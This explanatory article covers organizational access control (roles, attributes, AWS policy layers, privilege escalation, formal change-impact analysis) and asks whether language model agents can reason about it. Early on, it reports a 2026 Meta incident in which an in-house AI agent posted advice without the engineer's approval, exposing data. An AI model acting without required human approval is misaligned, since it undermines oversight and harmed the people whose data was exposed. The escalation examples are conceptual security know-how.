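# Can language model agents reason correctly about organizational access control policies?

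## How organizations control access, and why an AI's advice matters

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may see, change or run what. Organizations practise it through job roles, written rules, labels on documents, and software that grants or refuses each attempt to open a file. They have begun to hand parts of this work to language model agents. These are programs in which a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a search function or a command line. Employees ask agents who may see a document, have them write access rules, and take their advice on technical changes that can give other people access or take it away.

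In March 2026, wrong advice from an AI agent gave Meta staff access to company and user data they were not authorized to view. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. According to The Information, which drew on internal messages and an incident report, a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze the question, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, and the data was exposed for almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its severity scale.

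Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Clayton also said that the agent took no technical action beyond posting its answer, that a footer marked the answer as automated, and that the engineer who acted on it could have avoided the incident by making other checks. This is the company's own account, though Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source who saw no evidence of anyone using the access. The article also says that Meta's internal report listed additional, unspecified issues behind the breach, so the bad advice was probably one of several causes. Neither outlet names the setting the employee changed.

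The usual precaution with a program that might misbehave is to give it few permissions. That would have done little here, because the employee who followed the advice already had permission to make the change. Nik Kairinos, who runs a company that sells AI safety tools, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach and "just needed a human to trust its output". He has a commercial interest in this view, but Clayton's account supports the same conclusion. An organization that takes advice from an agent depends on the agent understanding what a change will let other people do.

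### Requests, policies and the access matrix

Each attempt to use a protected resource is a request with four parts: who is asking, what action they want to perform, on which resource, and in what circumstances. In *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) call these the subject, operation, object and environment conditions, and give time, location and threat level as examples of environment conditions. A policy is a set of rules that allows or denies each possible request, and the requests it allows are its permit set. Authentication, which is verifying that the person asking is who they claim to be, is a separate step that the rest of this discussion takes as done.

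The simplest picture of a policy is a grid, which *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) called the access matrix. Each row represents a user (or, more generally, a context with its own powers), each column represents a thing to protect, and each cell lists the actions that user may perform on that thing. Here is the matrix for an invented firm with three employees and three resources.

| | Payroll file | Customer records | Staff handbook |
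|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, payroll manager | read, write | none | read |
| Marek, support engineer | none | read, write | read |
| Dana, support contractor | none | read | read |

Three people, three resources and two actions make 18 possible requests, if circumstances play no part. The policy allows eight of them and denies ten, including Marek's request to read the payroll file.

Large organizations don't store their policies as a full table like this, because most of the cells would be empty. Lampson described an alternative called an access control list, which is attached to each resource and records who may do what with it. Each list corresponds to one column of the table. The list for the customer records would read "Marek: read, write; Dana: read". This makes it easy to see who can open a given resource, but finding everything Dana can open means checking the list of every resource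 in the firm. Removing her access when her contract ends requires the same search, and Hu and colleagues warn that users accumulate privileges over time when owners fail to revoke access.

Role-based access control (RBAC) puts a layer in between. Administrators attach permissions to roles and make people members of roles, which is the central notion in Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn, in *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*; NIST traces the formal model to a 1992 paper by Ferraiolo and Kuhn. Four roles reproduce the table:

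- "staff" may read the handbook
- "payroll" may read and write the payroll file
- "support" may read the customer records
- "records editor" may write to the customer records

Everyone holds the staff role. Ines also holds payroll, Dana holds support, and Marek holds both support and records editor. When a second support contractor arrives, an administrator can give her two roles without editing any access lists. However, a change to a role affects everyone who holds it.

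Roles are also poorly suited to access that depends on conditions. A hospital may want to let only staff with recent privacy training open medical records, and may also want to restrict access by location. With roles alone, an administrator would have to create many narrow roles to express this, a problem practitioners call role explosion. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) addresses this with rules that test properties of the person, the resource and the circumstances. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a single rule lets every nurse practitioner in cardiology open heart patients' files. If a nurse moves to another department, her access changes as soon as someone updates her record, without any change to the rule.

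The invented firm might adopt a rule that anyone in the support department may read customer records on weekdays if they have completed privacy training this year. Dana's cell would then no longer hold a plain "read", because her access would depend on the day and on her training record. A person or model that understands the rule perfectly but has an outdated copy of her training record will still give the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues describe access control lists and RBAC as in some ways special cases of the attribute-based method, with access control lists testing only identity and RBAC testing only role.

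### When no rule applies, and when two rules conflict

Most systems refuse any request that their rules don't mention, a convention known as default deny. Saltzer and Schroeder called it "fail-safe defaults" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial whose design principles security engineers still use, and gave a practical reason for it. If an administrator forgets to grant Marek something he needs, Marek finds out the same morning and complains, but if the administrator forgets to forbid something, Marek has no reason to report it, and the gap can stay open through months of normal use.

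Conflicts need a convention too. Suppose that the firm, after a leak, adds a rule that contractors may not read customer records. Dana's support role allows her to read them and the new rule forbids it. Under the deny-overrides convention the prohibition wins however many other rules allow the request. With both conventions in force, the system allows a request exactly when at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does. If A is the set of all requests that some allow rule matches, and D the set that some deny rule matches, then

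permit set = A \ D,

that is, everything in A that is not also in D. In the firm the new rule cuts the permit set from eight requests to seven. Giving Dana a second role that allows reading would not help her, since her request is in A already and D still removes it. Deleting the prohibition would let her back in, even though the deletion grants nothing on its face, and a reviewer who looks only for new "allow" lines would miss it.

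Amazon's cloud business, AWS, works this way in its identity and access management system (IAM), where customers record identities and their permissions. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives a policy with two statements. The first allows IAM actions whose names begin with "Get" or "List", and the second denies IAM actions whose names end in "Report". An action that creates a policy matches neither statement, so the system refuses it by default. GetOrganizationsAccessReport matches both, and the system refuses it because the denial overrides the permission. Requests for reports still fail if an administrator later adds a policy that grants access to them. The default denial does not apply to an account's root user, who has full access (AWS, 2025).

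Cedar, a language Amazon developed for writing access policies, denies every request when the set of policies is empty. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's decision program denies by default, lets a prohibition override any permission, and returns the same answer regardless of the order in which it evaluates the policies. Someone reading a long policy therefore doesn't have to track which rule comes first. These are conventions, and other systems can use different ones. XACML, an older policy language, offers several algorithms for combining rules that disagree, so the same two rules can produce different decisions in different systems. To interpret a policy's rules, a reader has to know which convention applies.

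### What "understanding access control" covers

A claim that a model understands access control could refer to any of five tasks, and the invented firm has an example of each.

The narrowest task is deciding a request, such as whether Dana may write to the customer records. The table contains everything needed to answer, and the answer is no. Longer policies with more conditions make the task harder, but each request still has one right answer, which a program can compute.

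Judging need-to-know requires more than looking up permissions in the table. The table allows Marek to read every customer record, but need-to-know forbids him from looking up his neighbor out of curiosity, because none of his present tasks requires that record. Saltzer and Schroeder treat the military version of this rule as an example of least privilege, the principle that each user and program holds only the permissions its work needs. They also describe an inventory system whose reports reveal how well the warehouse manager is doing, and suggest restricting those reports to people with a legitimate reason to judge his work. No list of names settles what counts as a legitimate reason. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, so that a human has an opportunity to judge the need.

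An access decision also depends on whose authority applies. Suppose the firm runs an agent under an account that can read all three resources, and Dana asks it for the average salary. The policy allows the request if it counts as the agent's and denies it if it counts as Dana's. Hu and colleagues hold that a computer performs every operation on behalf of some person or organization with the authority for it. But the software that checks permissions may receive only the name of the agent's account, in which case the agent has to keep track of the person behind the request.

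Writing a policy means turning an intention into rules. For example, a manager might say that contractors should see only the customers they are working with. Whoever writes the rule has to find out where the firm records which contractor works with which customer, whether "see" includes downloading, and when the access ends. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted that users who must translate their protection needs "into a radically different specification language" will make errors. Rules that are too loose are harder to notice than rules that are too strict, because they usually don't bring complaints.

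The remaining task is to recognize when a change widens access, letting somebody do something the policy denied before. Suppose Dana asks to see her own pay, and an administrator adds "read the payroll file" to the staff role. Dana can now read her own pay, but she, Marek and the rest of the staff can also read everybody else's. An agent that recommended this change would have solved Dana's problem by exposing every salary in the firm to all its staff. Some changes widen access indirectly. Saltzer and Schroeder ask, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" They point out that answering this requires checking not only O'Hara's present access but also whether he can change who has access to the file, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on up the chain. Lampson's matrix can represent this kind of power with an "owner" entry, whose holder can add permissions on that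 resource for anyone. If Marek owned the customer records, he could give Ines access to them, but the table above would not show this because it lists only reading and writing.

A model that decides a single request correctly has applied given rules to one cell of the table. Need-to-know and authority depend on facts that the rules may not contain, such as what Marek is working on or who sent the agent its instruction. Writing a policy or judging a change to it involves every cell at once, so a model can decide a hundred sample requests correctly and still miss another request that a new rule lets through.

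## Excess permissions in real cloud systems

The invented firm's policy fits in a table of nine cells, so anyone can check it for unneeded access. A company that uses a cloud provider has many policies, written by different people for different purposes, and what an employee or program can do depends on all of them together. This makes the principle of least privilege hard to follow and to check.

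Least privilege requires the set of requests an identity can make successfully, E, to equal the set its work needs, N. The excess is E \ N. E is the identity's effective permissions, which result from combining every applicable policy. N depends on what the job is, which may not be recorded anywhere.

Effective permissions can differ from an organization's own records. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, describes a case on an IRS cloud data platform. The IRS had removed some users' permissions in its access management system, but they could still reach 38 datasets on the platform, including one with more than 360 million individual taxpayer records. The platform runs in a separate Treasury cloud, and its team never received the automatic notice that should have prompted them to remove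 these users. Some of the users logged in, though the auditors found no unauthorized access to taxpayer records in the logs.

### How Amazon's cloud combines its policies

On AWS, six types of policy can affect a single request. Two grant access and four limit it, and a deny statement in any of them overrides every grant.

| Policy type | What it applies to | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | a user, group or role | grants |
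| Resource policy | a resource, such as a storage bucket | grants |
| Service control policy | the identities in an organization's accounts | limits |
| Resource control policy | the resources in an organization's accounts | limits |
| Permissions boundary | one user or role | limits |
| Session policy | one temporary session | limits |

Within a single account, the two types of grant add up, while a request has to fall inside every limit, as AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains. For a program that works under a role, the usual result is

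E = ((I ∪ R) ∩ O ∩ B ∩ S) \ D.

Here I is the set of requests that identity policies allow, and R is the set that resource policies allow. O is what the organization-wide limits allow, B is what the boundary allows, and S is what the session policy allows. D is the set of requests that any deny statement matches. A limit that hasn't been set up removes no requests.

Suppose the invented firm moves its customer records and its staff handbook into two AWS storage buckets and runs an agent under a role called "support-agent". When Dana uses the agent, the firm starts a session limited to the handbook. The agent now tries to read a customer record, and AWS evaluates the request in this order:

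1. **Deny statements.** The firm denies all requests from outside its network. The agent is inside, so evaluation continues.
2. **Resource control policy.** The firm has added no limits of its own, and the default policy allows everything.
3. **Service control policy.** It allows the use of storage in this account.
4. **Resource policy.** The policy on the customer records bucket doesn't mention the agent, so it neither grants nor refuses the request.
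5. **Identity policy.** The role may read every bucket in the account, which supplies the grant the request needs.
6. **Permissions boundary.** It allows reading from storage but not writing, so the request passes.
7. **Session policy.** It allows only the handbook, so AWS refuses the request.

Someone who read only the role's identity policy would have expected AWS to allow the request. Removing a limit can widen access, as deleting a prohibition can. For example, if the firm stopped passing the session policy, the agent could read every customer record. AWS similarly warns that removing a permissions boundary may increase what a user can do.

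The formula has exceptions. If the bucket's policy granted access to the agent's role by name, the session limit would still block the request. If it named the agent's session instead, AWS would allow the request, because a missing permission in the identity policy, boundary or session policy does not restrict a grant made directly to a session. Two bucket policies that differ only in how they name the same agent can therefore produce opposite results. For encryption keys, a grant in an identity policy is not enough by itself, because the key's own policy must explicitly allow access.

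Even people who know these rules well can easily get them wrong. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) gives an example of a bucket policy that allows one user, Carlos, and describes it as specifying that only Carlos can access the bucket. But according to the same page, a grant in either an identity policy or a resource policy is enough, so a colleague whose identity policy allows access to the bucket could also open it.

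Someone investigating a role may also be unable to see every layer. Members of an organization need a specific permission to check whether organization-wide limits affect them, and AWS tells them to ask their administrator whether such a limit is blocking a request. *SkyEye* (2025), a paper on finding weaknesses in AWS permissions, concludes that nobody can determine effective permissions accurately without considering the layers together.

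### How grants outgrow the work

Much of the excess comes from wildcards, patterns that stand for many actions or resources at once. An administrator who writes a wildcard for "all storage actions" doesn't have to find out which of them a program uses. Wildcards also match resources by name, regardless of what the resources are for. In AWS's example, Carlos's own policy denies him access to every bucket with "log" in its name, and that pattern would also match a bucket called "catalog". In an allow statement, the same kind of accidental match would grant unintended access, including to any matching bucket created later.

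Developers also give the same policy to many programs. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) studies serverless applications, which consist of small functions that the cloud provider runs on demand. One application, a task manager, has five functions and a single database table. All five functions share a policy with six permissions, although each needs only one, so the application has 30 grants where five would be enough. The function that lists tasks can also delete them, and so could an attacker who took control of it.

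Other permissions were reasonable when granted but are no longer used. Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022), in *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning*, call permissions that an identity holds but never uses "dormant". They explain that administrators put people into groups and give each group everything that any of its members uses, and that policies seldom shrink when employees change teams. Jamison (2026), in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control*, reports on an audit of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which found that 17% of employees who transferred within the agency kept access they no longer needed, and that the agency was slow to disable 20% of the sampled accounts of employees who had left.

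A policy can even gain permissions without any action by the customer. AWS maintains ready-made policies, including one that was supposed to let its support service see only metadata. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to that policy.

### Permissions that lead to more permissions

Some permissions allow their holder to obtain others. Security researchers call this privilege escalation when an attacker uses it to get past the access originally granted. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, model the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records, as a chain of three grants:

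- A server may act under a role that lets it do its work.
- That role may switch to another role.
- The other role may read stored data.

Each grant is plausible by itself. Servers need a role to do anything, roles often switch to other roles for particular jobs, and some role has to be able to read the data. An administrator who reviewed the server's role would have found that it had no permission to read customer records. But together the grants let whoever controlled the server read the data.

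Finding such chains takes a repeated calculation. Let A(e) be the permissions that an identity e holds. Whenever permissions flow from one identity to another, for example from a role to the server that acts under it, the receiving identity's set grows:

A′(e₂) = A(e₂) ∪ A(e₁), for every e₁ whose permissions flow to e₂.

The program repeats this step until no set changes. It then checks whether an identity now holds a permission that would open another flow, such as permission to take on a new role, and continues from there. In the Capital One model, the server first receives permission to switch roles, then uses it to get the stored data.

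Hu and Khurshid reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations for ways to open such flows, and grouped what they found into 219 templates. In only 15 of these does an identity request more permissions directly. In another 149, the identity gets another service to grant them. The rest involve joining a group or role, running code under another identity, or taking over another identity's credentials. A reviewer who looks only for permission to edit policies will therefore miss most of these templates. None of the four existing detection methods that Hu and Khurshid examined fully covered any of the five categories.

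The CBP audit found escalation risks across the agency's network, though not specifically in a cloud. All of the more than 76,000 network users could use a highly privileged service account to change passwords and access permissions, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. The auditors also found over 100 paths to administrator-level access. CBP blamed human error and difficulty tracking account changes over time, and has since revoked the excessive privileges the audit identified.

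### Measuring the excess

To measure excess permissions, researchers need to estimate N, the access that the work requires. One approach treats the access recorded in an identity's activity logs as the access it needs. Kazdagli and colleagues compared permissions with data access at eight commercial organizations and found that identities could reach between 1.4 and 29.9 times as much data as they used. The researchers had ties to Symmetry Systems, a security company, and had worked with the organizations, so the sample may not be typical.

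Logs can also help tighten policies. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, built a tool that computes a narrower policy for an AWS role from its log in under a minute. They checked that the new policies still allowed legitimate requests held back from the tool. But a log contains only what happened during the period it covers, so a program that closes a company's books once a year may appear to need no permissions in a log of the other eleven months.

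Yeboah-Duako and Datta worked from program code instead, which also includes tasks that rarely run. They analyzed 789 serverless AWS applications, with 1,293 functions, from public GitHub repositories. Their tool, PrivLess, traces the code that each function can run, lists its calls to AWS services, and looks up the permission that each call requires. It then expands the wildcards in the developer's policy and compares the permissions granted with those required. Code analysis misses some needs, such as automatic logging, so the tool also keeps certain permissions from the original policy that fit what the function does.

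| | Granted | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions across all applications | 538,390 | 1,896 |
| Mean per application | 683.37 | 2.40 |
| Median per application | 9 | 1 |
| Applications with permissions usable for escalation | 93 | 19 |
| Applications with permissions usable to hide an attack | 12 | 0 |

PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%. Medians describe a typical application better than totals do, because the 184 applications with wildcards in their lists of actions received about 98% of all granted permissions. In one application, a wildcard for a deployment service accounted for 517 of 570 grants. Wildcards for resources were far more common, appearing in 79.8% of applications, and 354 applications had a policy that covered any resource in the account. In 88.6% of applications, all functions shared a single policy.

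If the tool had missed permissions that the applications needed, it would have overstated the excess. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested for this by running functions from their case-study applications under the original and the reduced policies. On a local imitation of AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved the same under both. On AWS itself, 21 did, but eight of the other ten belonged to an application that the researchers could not deploy there. They attribute only one failure to a permission that the tool wrongly removed because it missed a call made through third-party code. The study leaves out resource policies. It is good evidence about published code but weaker evidence about companies' private systems, since a bank, for example, may secure its systems more carefully than an open-source project does.

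### Ranking risky changes with activity logs

Security staff who review dozens of policy changes a day have to decide which to examine first. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, 2026) tests whether activity logs help them decide. Its dataset, AWS-IAM-ContextBench, contains 534 observations from controlled runs in an AWS test account. The observations cover 13 families of scenarios, such as attaching a policy to a role, exposing stored secrets or removing a permissions boundary.

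Elsharkawy trained three versions of a statistical model to predict how urgently an analyst should review each event. Using only information about the policy, the model produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.40 with the reference ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Adding facts about the surrounding systems raised this to 0.57, and adding activity logs raised it to 0.97. The versions were also compared on 207 matched pairs of events, in which the policy and surroundings were identical and only the behavior differed. In one pair, somebody attached the same administrator policy in both events. In the first event, they did so after a normal login with a second authentication factor. In the second, they used unfamiliar software and no second factor, after several failed attempts to look up permissions. The version with logs ranked the suspicious event higher in 200 of the pairs,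 while the policy-only version gave both events in every pair the same score because their policies were identical.

These results are less impressive than they look because an algorithm, not a human analyst, set the reference ranking. It based the ranking partly on how unusual the login was and when the activity took place. Only the logs contain that kind of information, so the policy-only version had little chance of matching the ranking. The advantage of having logs also depended on how many events an analyst could review. Among the 50 highest-ranked events, the version with logs caught 28 of the 30 high-priority cases, while the version with only policies and surroundings caught all 30. Logs may well help to find suspicious changes, but this study can't show how closely the ranking would match real analysts' judgment.

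Logs also do not affect what access a change grants. Both events in a matched pair granted the same access, and a well-behaved administrator can widen access by mistake after a normal login.

### What this means for a language model

A language model asked whether "support-agent" can read customer records can interpret every line of the role's identity policy correctly and still give the wrong answer if it sees only that policy. A sound reply would say that this policy grants the access, but that the result also depends on the bucket's policy, the organization's limits, the boundary and the session. An agent with access to the account could look up some of these, but its own identity may lack permission to see them all. Programs that compare policies by logic have the same problem, because they can analyze only the layers they are given.

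Language models learn partly from public code, so they may also learn to treat excess permissions as normal. Excess permissions don't stop a program from working, so developers can publish it and others can copy it without noticing them. The applications in the PrivLess study came from GitHub projects with at least ten stars, and only 6.6% of them relied on a separate policy for each function. A model that imitated the most common pattern in this code would write one policy for the whole application, with a wildcard in place of the resource name.

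## What it means for a change to widen access, and whether models notice

Whether an edit to a written policy gives anybody new access has an exact answer, which depends on the sets of requests the policy permits before and after the edit. In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) write sem(P), short for "semantics", for the set of requests that a policy P permits. This set depends on what the policy does, not on how it is worded, so two policies that look very different can permit the same requests.

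A change from P to Q widens access exactly when

sem(Q) ⊈ sem(P),

which means that at least one request is in sem(Q) but not in sem(P). Any such request is a counterexample to the claim that the change allows nothing new.

Suppose the invented firm sorts its files into four folders (sales, payroll, contracts and marketing) and has three roles (analyst, contractor and manager). Someone in each role can ask to read or write in each folder, so there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible requests. Here are three policies the firm might have.

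| Policy | Rule | Requests allowed | New compared with P | Lost compared with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Analysts may read the sales folder | 1 | – | – |
| Q | Analysts may read every folder | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| R | Contractors may read the sales folder | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Replacing P with Q widens access because it lets analysts also read payroll, contracts and marketing. Going back from Q to P does not widen access. Replacing P with R leaves the total at one request but still widens access, because Dana and the other contractors can now read sales figures that P denied them. The analysts lose their access, but that doesn't offset the contractors' gain.

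### What a count of requests can tell

Some researchers measure how permissive a policy is by counting the requests it allows. This is easy when only 24 requests are possible. On AWS, however, a rule can cover every file whose name matches a pattern, and infinitely many names may match. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) therefore count only names up to a maximum length, which they set at 100 characters for AWS policies. The count depends heavily on this limit, because each extra character that a wildcard may cover multiplies the number of matching names by about 95, the number of printable ASCII characters.

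Counts are useful for judging how large an opening is. AWS considers a policy public if it grants access beyond a small set of trusted accounts, networks or users. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) points out that a policy may look public if each IP address is treated as a separate trusted entity, and develops a way to count the addresses instead.

But a count of allowed requests can't show whether a change allowed any new ones, as policy R demonstrates, and such changes are easy to produce. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers compared 546 altered AWS policies with the originals, most of which came from user forums through an earlier benchmark. Of the 520 comparisons that finished in time, 302 altered policies allowed everything the original did and more, 48 allowed less, and 126 were equivalent. The other 44 allowed some new requests and refused some old ones, so the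 total number allowed could have gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Under the definition above, these 44 changes and the 302 widened access, making 346 of the 520.

### How a program finds the new requests

For the invented firm, a program could try all 24 requests on both policies, but this soon becomes impractical as policies grow. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) studied the policy of a real program for managing academic conferences. Describing that policy took 50 yes/no variables, which have about a million billion possible combinations.

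Their tool, Margrave, stores a policy as a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes/no questions such as whether the person is a student or the action is "assign". Each path ends in a decision, and identical branches are stored only once. Margrave merges the diagrams of the old and new policies into one whose endpoints record both decisions, for example "denied before, allowed now". Fisler and colleagues call this change-impact analysis. Comparing two versions of the conference policy took two milliseconds, not counting the time to build their diagrams.

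In the main Margrave example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy, and a careless administrator gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new policy allows and the old one did not. There are eight because the teaching assistant may or may not also hold the student role, the request may be to view or assign grades, and the grades may be internal or external. Four of the eight involve external grades, which only faculty should be responsible for. The administrator could spot the mistake from this list without having written a rule about who may assign external grades. This is the main attraction of comparing two versions of a policy, since few organizations have a complete list of the properties their policies should satisfy.

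Margrave's diagrams handle a fixed list of roles, actions and resources. Amazon's Zelkova also has to handle wildcards, IP addresses and other conditions, and it does this with SMT solvers. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. For the change from P to Q, the two policies become these formulas:

- P: role = analyst ∧ action = read ∧ folder = sales
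- Q: role = analyst ∧ action = read

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". To find out whether Q allows anything new, the solver searches for a request that satisfies Q ∧ ¬P. Q requires the role to be analyst and the action to be read, so P can fail only if the folder is not sales. The solver might return "analyst, read, payroll", a counterexample that an administrator can understand at once. In the other direction, P ∧ ¬Q is a contradiction, so the solver reports that no values satisfy it. This amounts to a proof covering every possible request, which no number of sample tests can provide.

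The two searches together produce one of four verdicts:

| Does Q ∧ ¬P have a solution? | Does P ∧ ¬Q have a solution? | Verdict on Q | Does the change widen access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent | no |
| no | yes | less permissive | no |
| yes | no | more permissive | yes |
| yes | yes | incomparable | yes |

Replacing P with R gives the last verdict. An administrator who looked only for the words "more permissive" would let it through.

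*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, the 2018 paper on Zelkova by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, gives a university example that shows why it is worth computing whether a change widens access. One policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. A second policy lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. The second policy allows everything the first does, but it also lets students open any other file in the folder, such as a class roster, and lets strangers read the answers. Its one prohibition names the answer file, which could easily reassure a hurried reader.

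Much of the work is translating the policy language exactly. The pattern "ab*bc" matches names that begin with "ab" and end with "bc", except "abc", which Zelkova has to exclude explicitly. In another case, a message queue accepts messages from anyone, provided they come through one approved source. If an administrator adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to this condition, the source has to be the approved one only when the request names a source. A request that names none then passes, so anyone can write to the queue.

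Problems of this kind are very hard in the worst case, but Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen policy questions within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova returns "unknown" when the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it can't translate. An organization that relies on such a tool has to investigate those results. The 2018 version gave only a verdict, and its developers planned to add a way for users to see the request behind it.

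Cedar's tools now do this. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source compiler that translates Cedar policies into formulas, with a computer-checked proof that the translation is correct. The proof guarantees that when the analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for every possible request (soundness), and that when the analysis reports a violation, at least one real case violates the property (completeness).

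The second guarantee requires care because a solver's raw answer may describe an impossible situation, such as a folder that contains itself. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) built and verified a program that repairs these answers and turns them into a concrete request with the relevant records. In tests on example applications, each query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and the analyses found potential mistakes in three of eight cases.

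### Ceilings and floors

A comparison with the old policy finds new access, but the old policy may already have been too generous. An organization can instead state limits that should survive every future change. A ceiling is the most a policy may allow, and a floor is the least it must allow. Both are policies themselves, so the same containment check applies:

- P respects a ceiling C if sem(P) ∩ s ⊆ sem(C), where s is the set of requests that the ceiling is about.
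- P respects a floor F if sem(F) ⊆ sem(P).

Suppose the firm decides that analysts may read the sales and marketing folders, and that no other reading is ever allowed. This rule is a ceiling of two requests. The firm also decides that analysts must always be able to read sales, which is a floor of one request. Policy P respects both. Q breaks the ceiling because it lets analysts read payroll. R breaks the ceiling because it lets contractors read sales, and the floor because it doesn't let analysts read sales. A policy that denies everything would respect every ceiling, so a firm that sets only ceilings could lock out its whole staff without failing a check.

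The set s prevents a ceiling from forbidding requests it was not meant to cover. The firm's ceiling is about reading, and without s it would also forbid every request to write. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues limit each ceiling to one type of user, one action and one type of resource. In Zelkova, an administrator writes the exception into the ceiling. To restrict reading of a department's files to the university's network, the administrator writes one statement that allows reading from that network and a second that allows all other actions from anywhere.

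The test for widening is a special case that uses the old policy as the ceiling. If the old policy is also the floor, a change passes only if the permit set stays the same, which is what a developer wants when tidying up a policy.

### Hard cases for the definition

Deleting a deny rule can widen access, as the earlier example with Dana showed. The newly allowed requests are those that the deleted rule matched, that some allow rule matches, and that no remaining deny rule matches. If the firm deletes a rule that keeps contractors out of payroll, but no allow rule lets them in, the permit set doesn't change. Two deletions that look alike can therefore have different effects, depending on rules that the edit didn't touch.

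Narrowing a prohibition can also widen access. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers describe a musician whose policy has one rule allowing everyone to read every file and another denying everyone access to every file, so nobody can read anything. When the musician exempts one set of songs and lyrics from the denial, those files become public, although the allow rule hasn't changed. Mistakes can also remove access people should have. In AWS's example of a photo-sharing application, a developer splits one long rule into three short ones and protects private files with a separate prohibition. The result looks equivalent, but owners can no longer open their own private photos.

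**Adding a person to a group.** Dana becomes an analyst, and the firm keeps policy P. In the table of 24 requests nothing has changed, since analysts could read the sales folder before and still can. But Dana herself couldn't, and now she can. To capture this, requests have to name people instead of roles, and the permit set has to depend on the firm's records as well as its policy. Let sem(P, S) be the set of requests allowed by policy P given records S, which list who holds which role and where each file is. A change from P and S to Q and T widens access when

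sem(Q, T) ⊈ sem(P, S).

In Dana's case, P and Q are the same policy, and only the records differ. A tool that compares the two policies will correctly report that they are equivalent, but that result doesn't show whether Dana's access changed. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) presents a framework for analyzing policies whose environment changes in this way.

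If someone moves a salary spreadsheet from the payroll folder to the sales folder, every analyst can read it, again without any edit to the policy. In Torlak's main example, an online learning platform lets all users take introductory computer science courses but closes courses in the "Premium" category to users without a premium plan. Adding a course to that category shuts those users out, so removing an introductory computer science course from it lets them in. Whoever reorganizes the catalog changes people's access, perhaps without thinking of it as a security decision.

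A policy change may not give anyone new access right away. For example, the firm might give an "auditor" role access to payroll before it has any auditors. Cedar's analysis considers all possible records that fit the application's data model, so it reports a widening. A check that uses only today's records finds no widening, even though the first auditor to join will gain access. The broader check is safer for policy edits, but checking a change in membership or location requires the actual records from before and after the change.

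The definition of widening covers good changes as well as bad ones. Hiring an analyst or saving a new report in the sales folder creates allowed requests that didn't exist before, so on a strict reading access widens every working day. The university described by Fisler and colleagues corrected its mistake with a policy that lets teaching assistants view and assign only internal grades. This still widens access compared with the policy that had no teaching assistants, as the university intended.

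What an organization wants to find is the unwanted part. If W is the set of new requests that someone with authority has approved, the unwanted part is

(sem(Q) \ sem(P)) \ W.

If a manager asked for analysts to be able to read marketing, and an administrator replaced P with Q, then of the three newly permitted requests, W contains only the one for marketing, and those for payroll and contracts are unwanted. A program can compute the difference between the policies, but W has to come from the manager. Similarly, Fisler and colleagues chose not to rank new permissions as worse than new refusals, because when an organization changes a policy to publish something, an unexpected refusal is the error.

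### What the existing experiments show about models

A direct test of whether language models detect widened access would give a model the old and new policies and ask which requests only the new one allows. The experiments described here measure related abilities, and they used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may do considerably better.

Early work looked for configuration mistakes of any kind. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Misconfiguration Detection for AWS Serverless Computing*, tested GPT-4o on 110 configuration files, 84 of which contained errors. With their method, SlsDetector, the model found about 88% of the errors, and about 73% of its reports were correct. But an error could be harmless to security, such as an unsupported setting that stops a program from deploying. The model also had no earlier version of each file to compare it with.

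More recent evidence concerns models that try to remove excess access. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested repairs to Terraform files, which describe the cloud resources engineers want. A scanner called Checkov had flagged a security problem in each file. The researchers gave a model the file and the text of the finding and asked for a minimal fix. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cleared the targeted finding in 80 of 96 cases.

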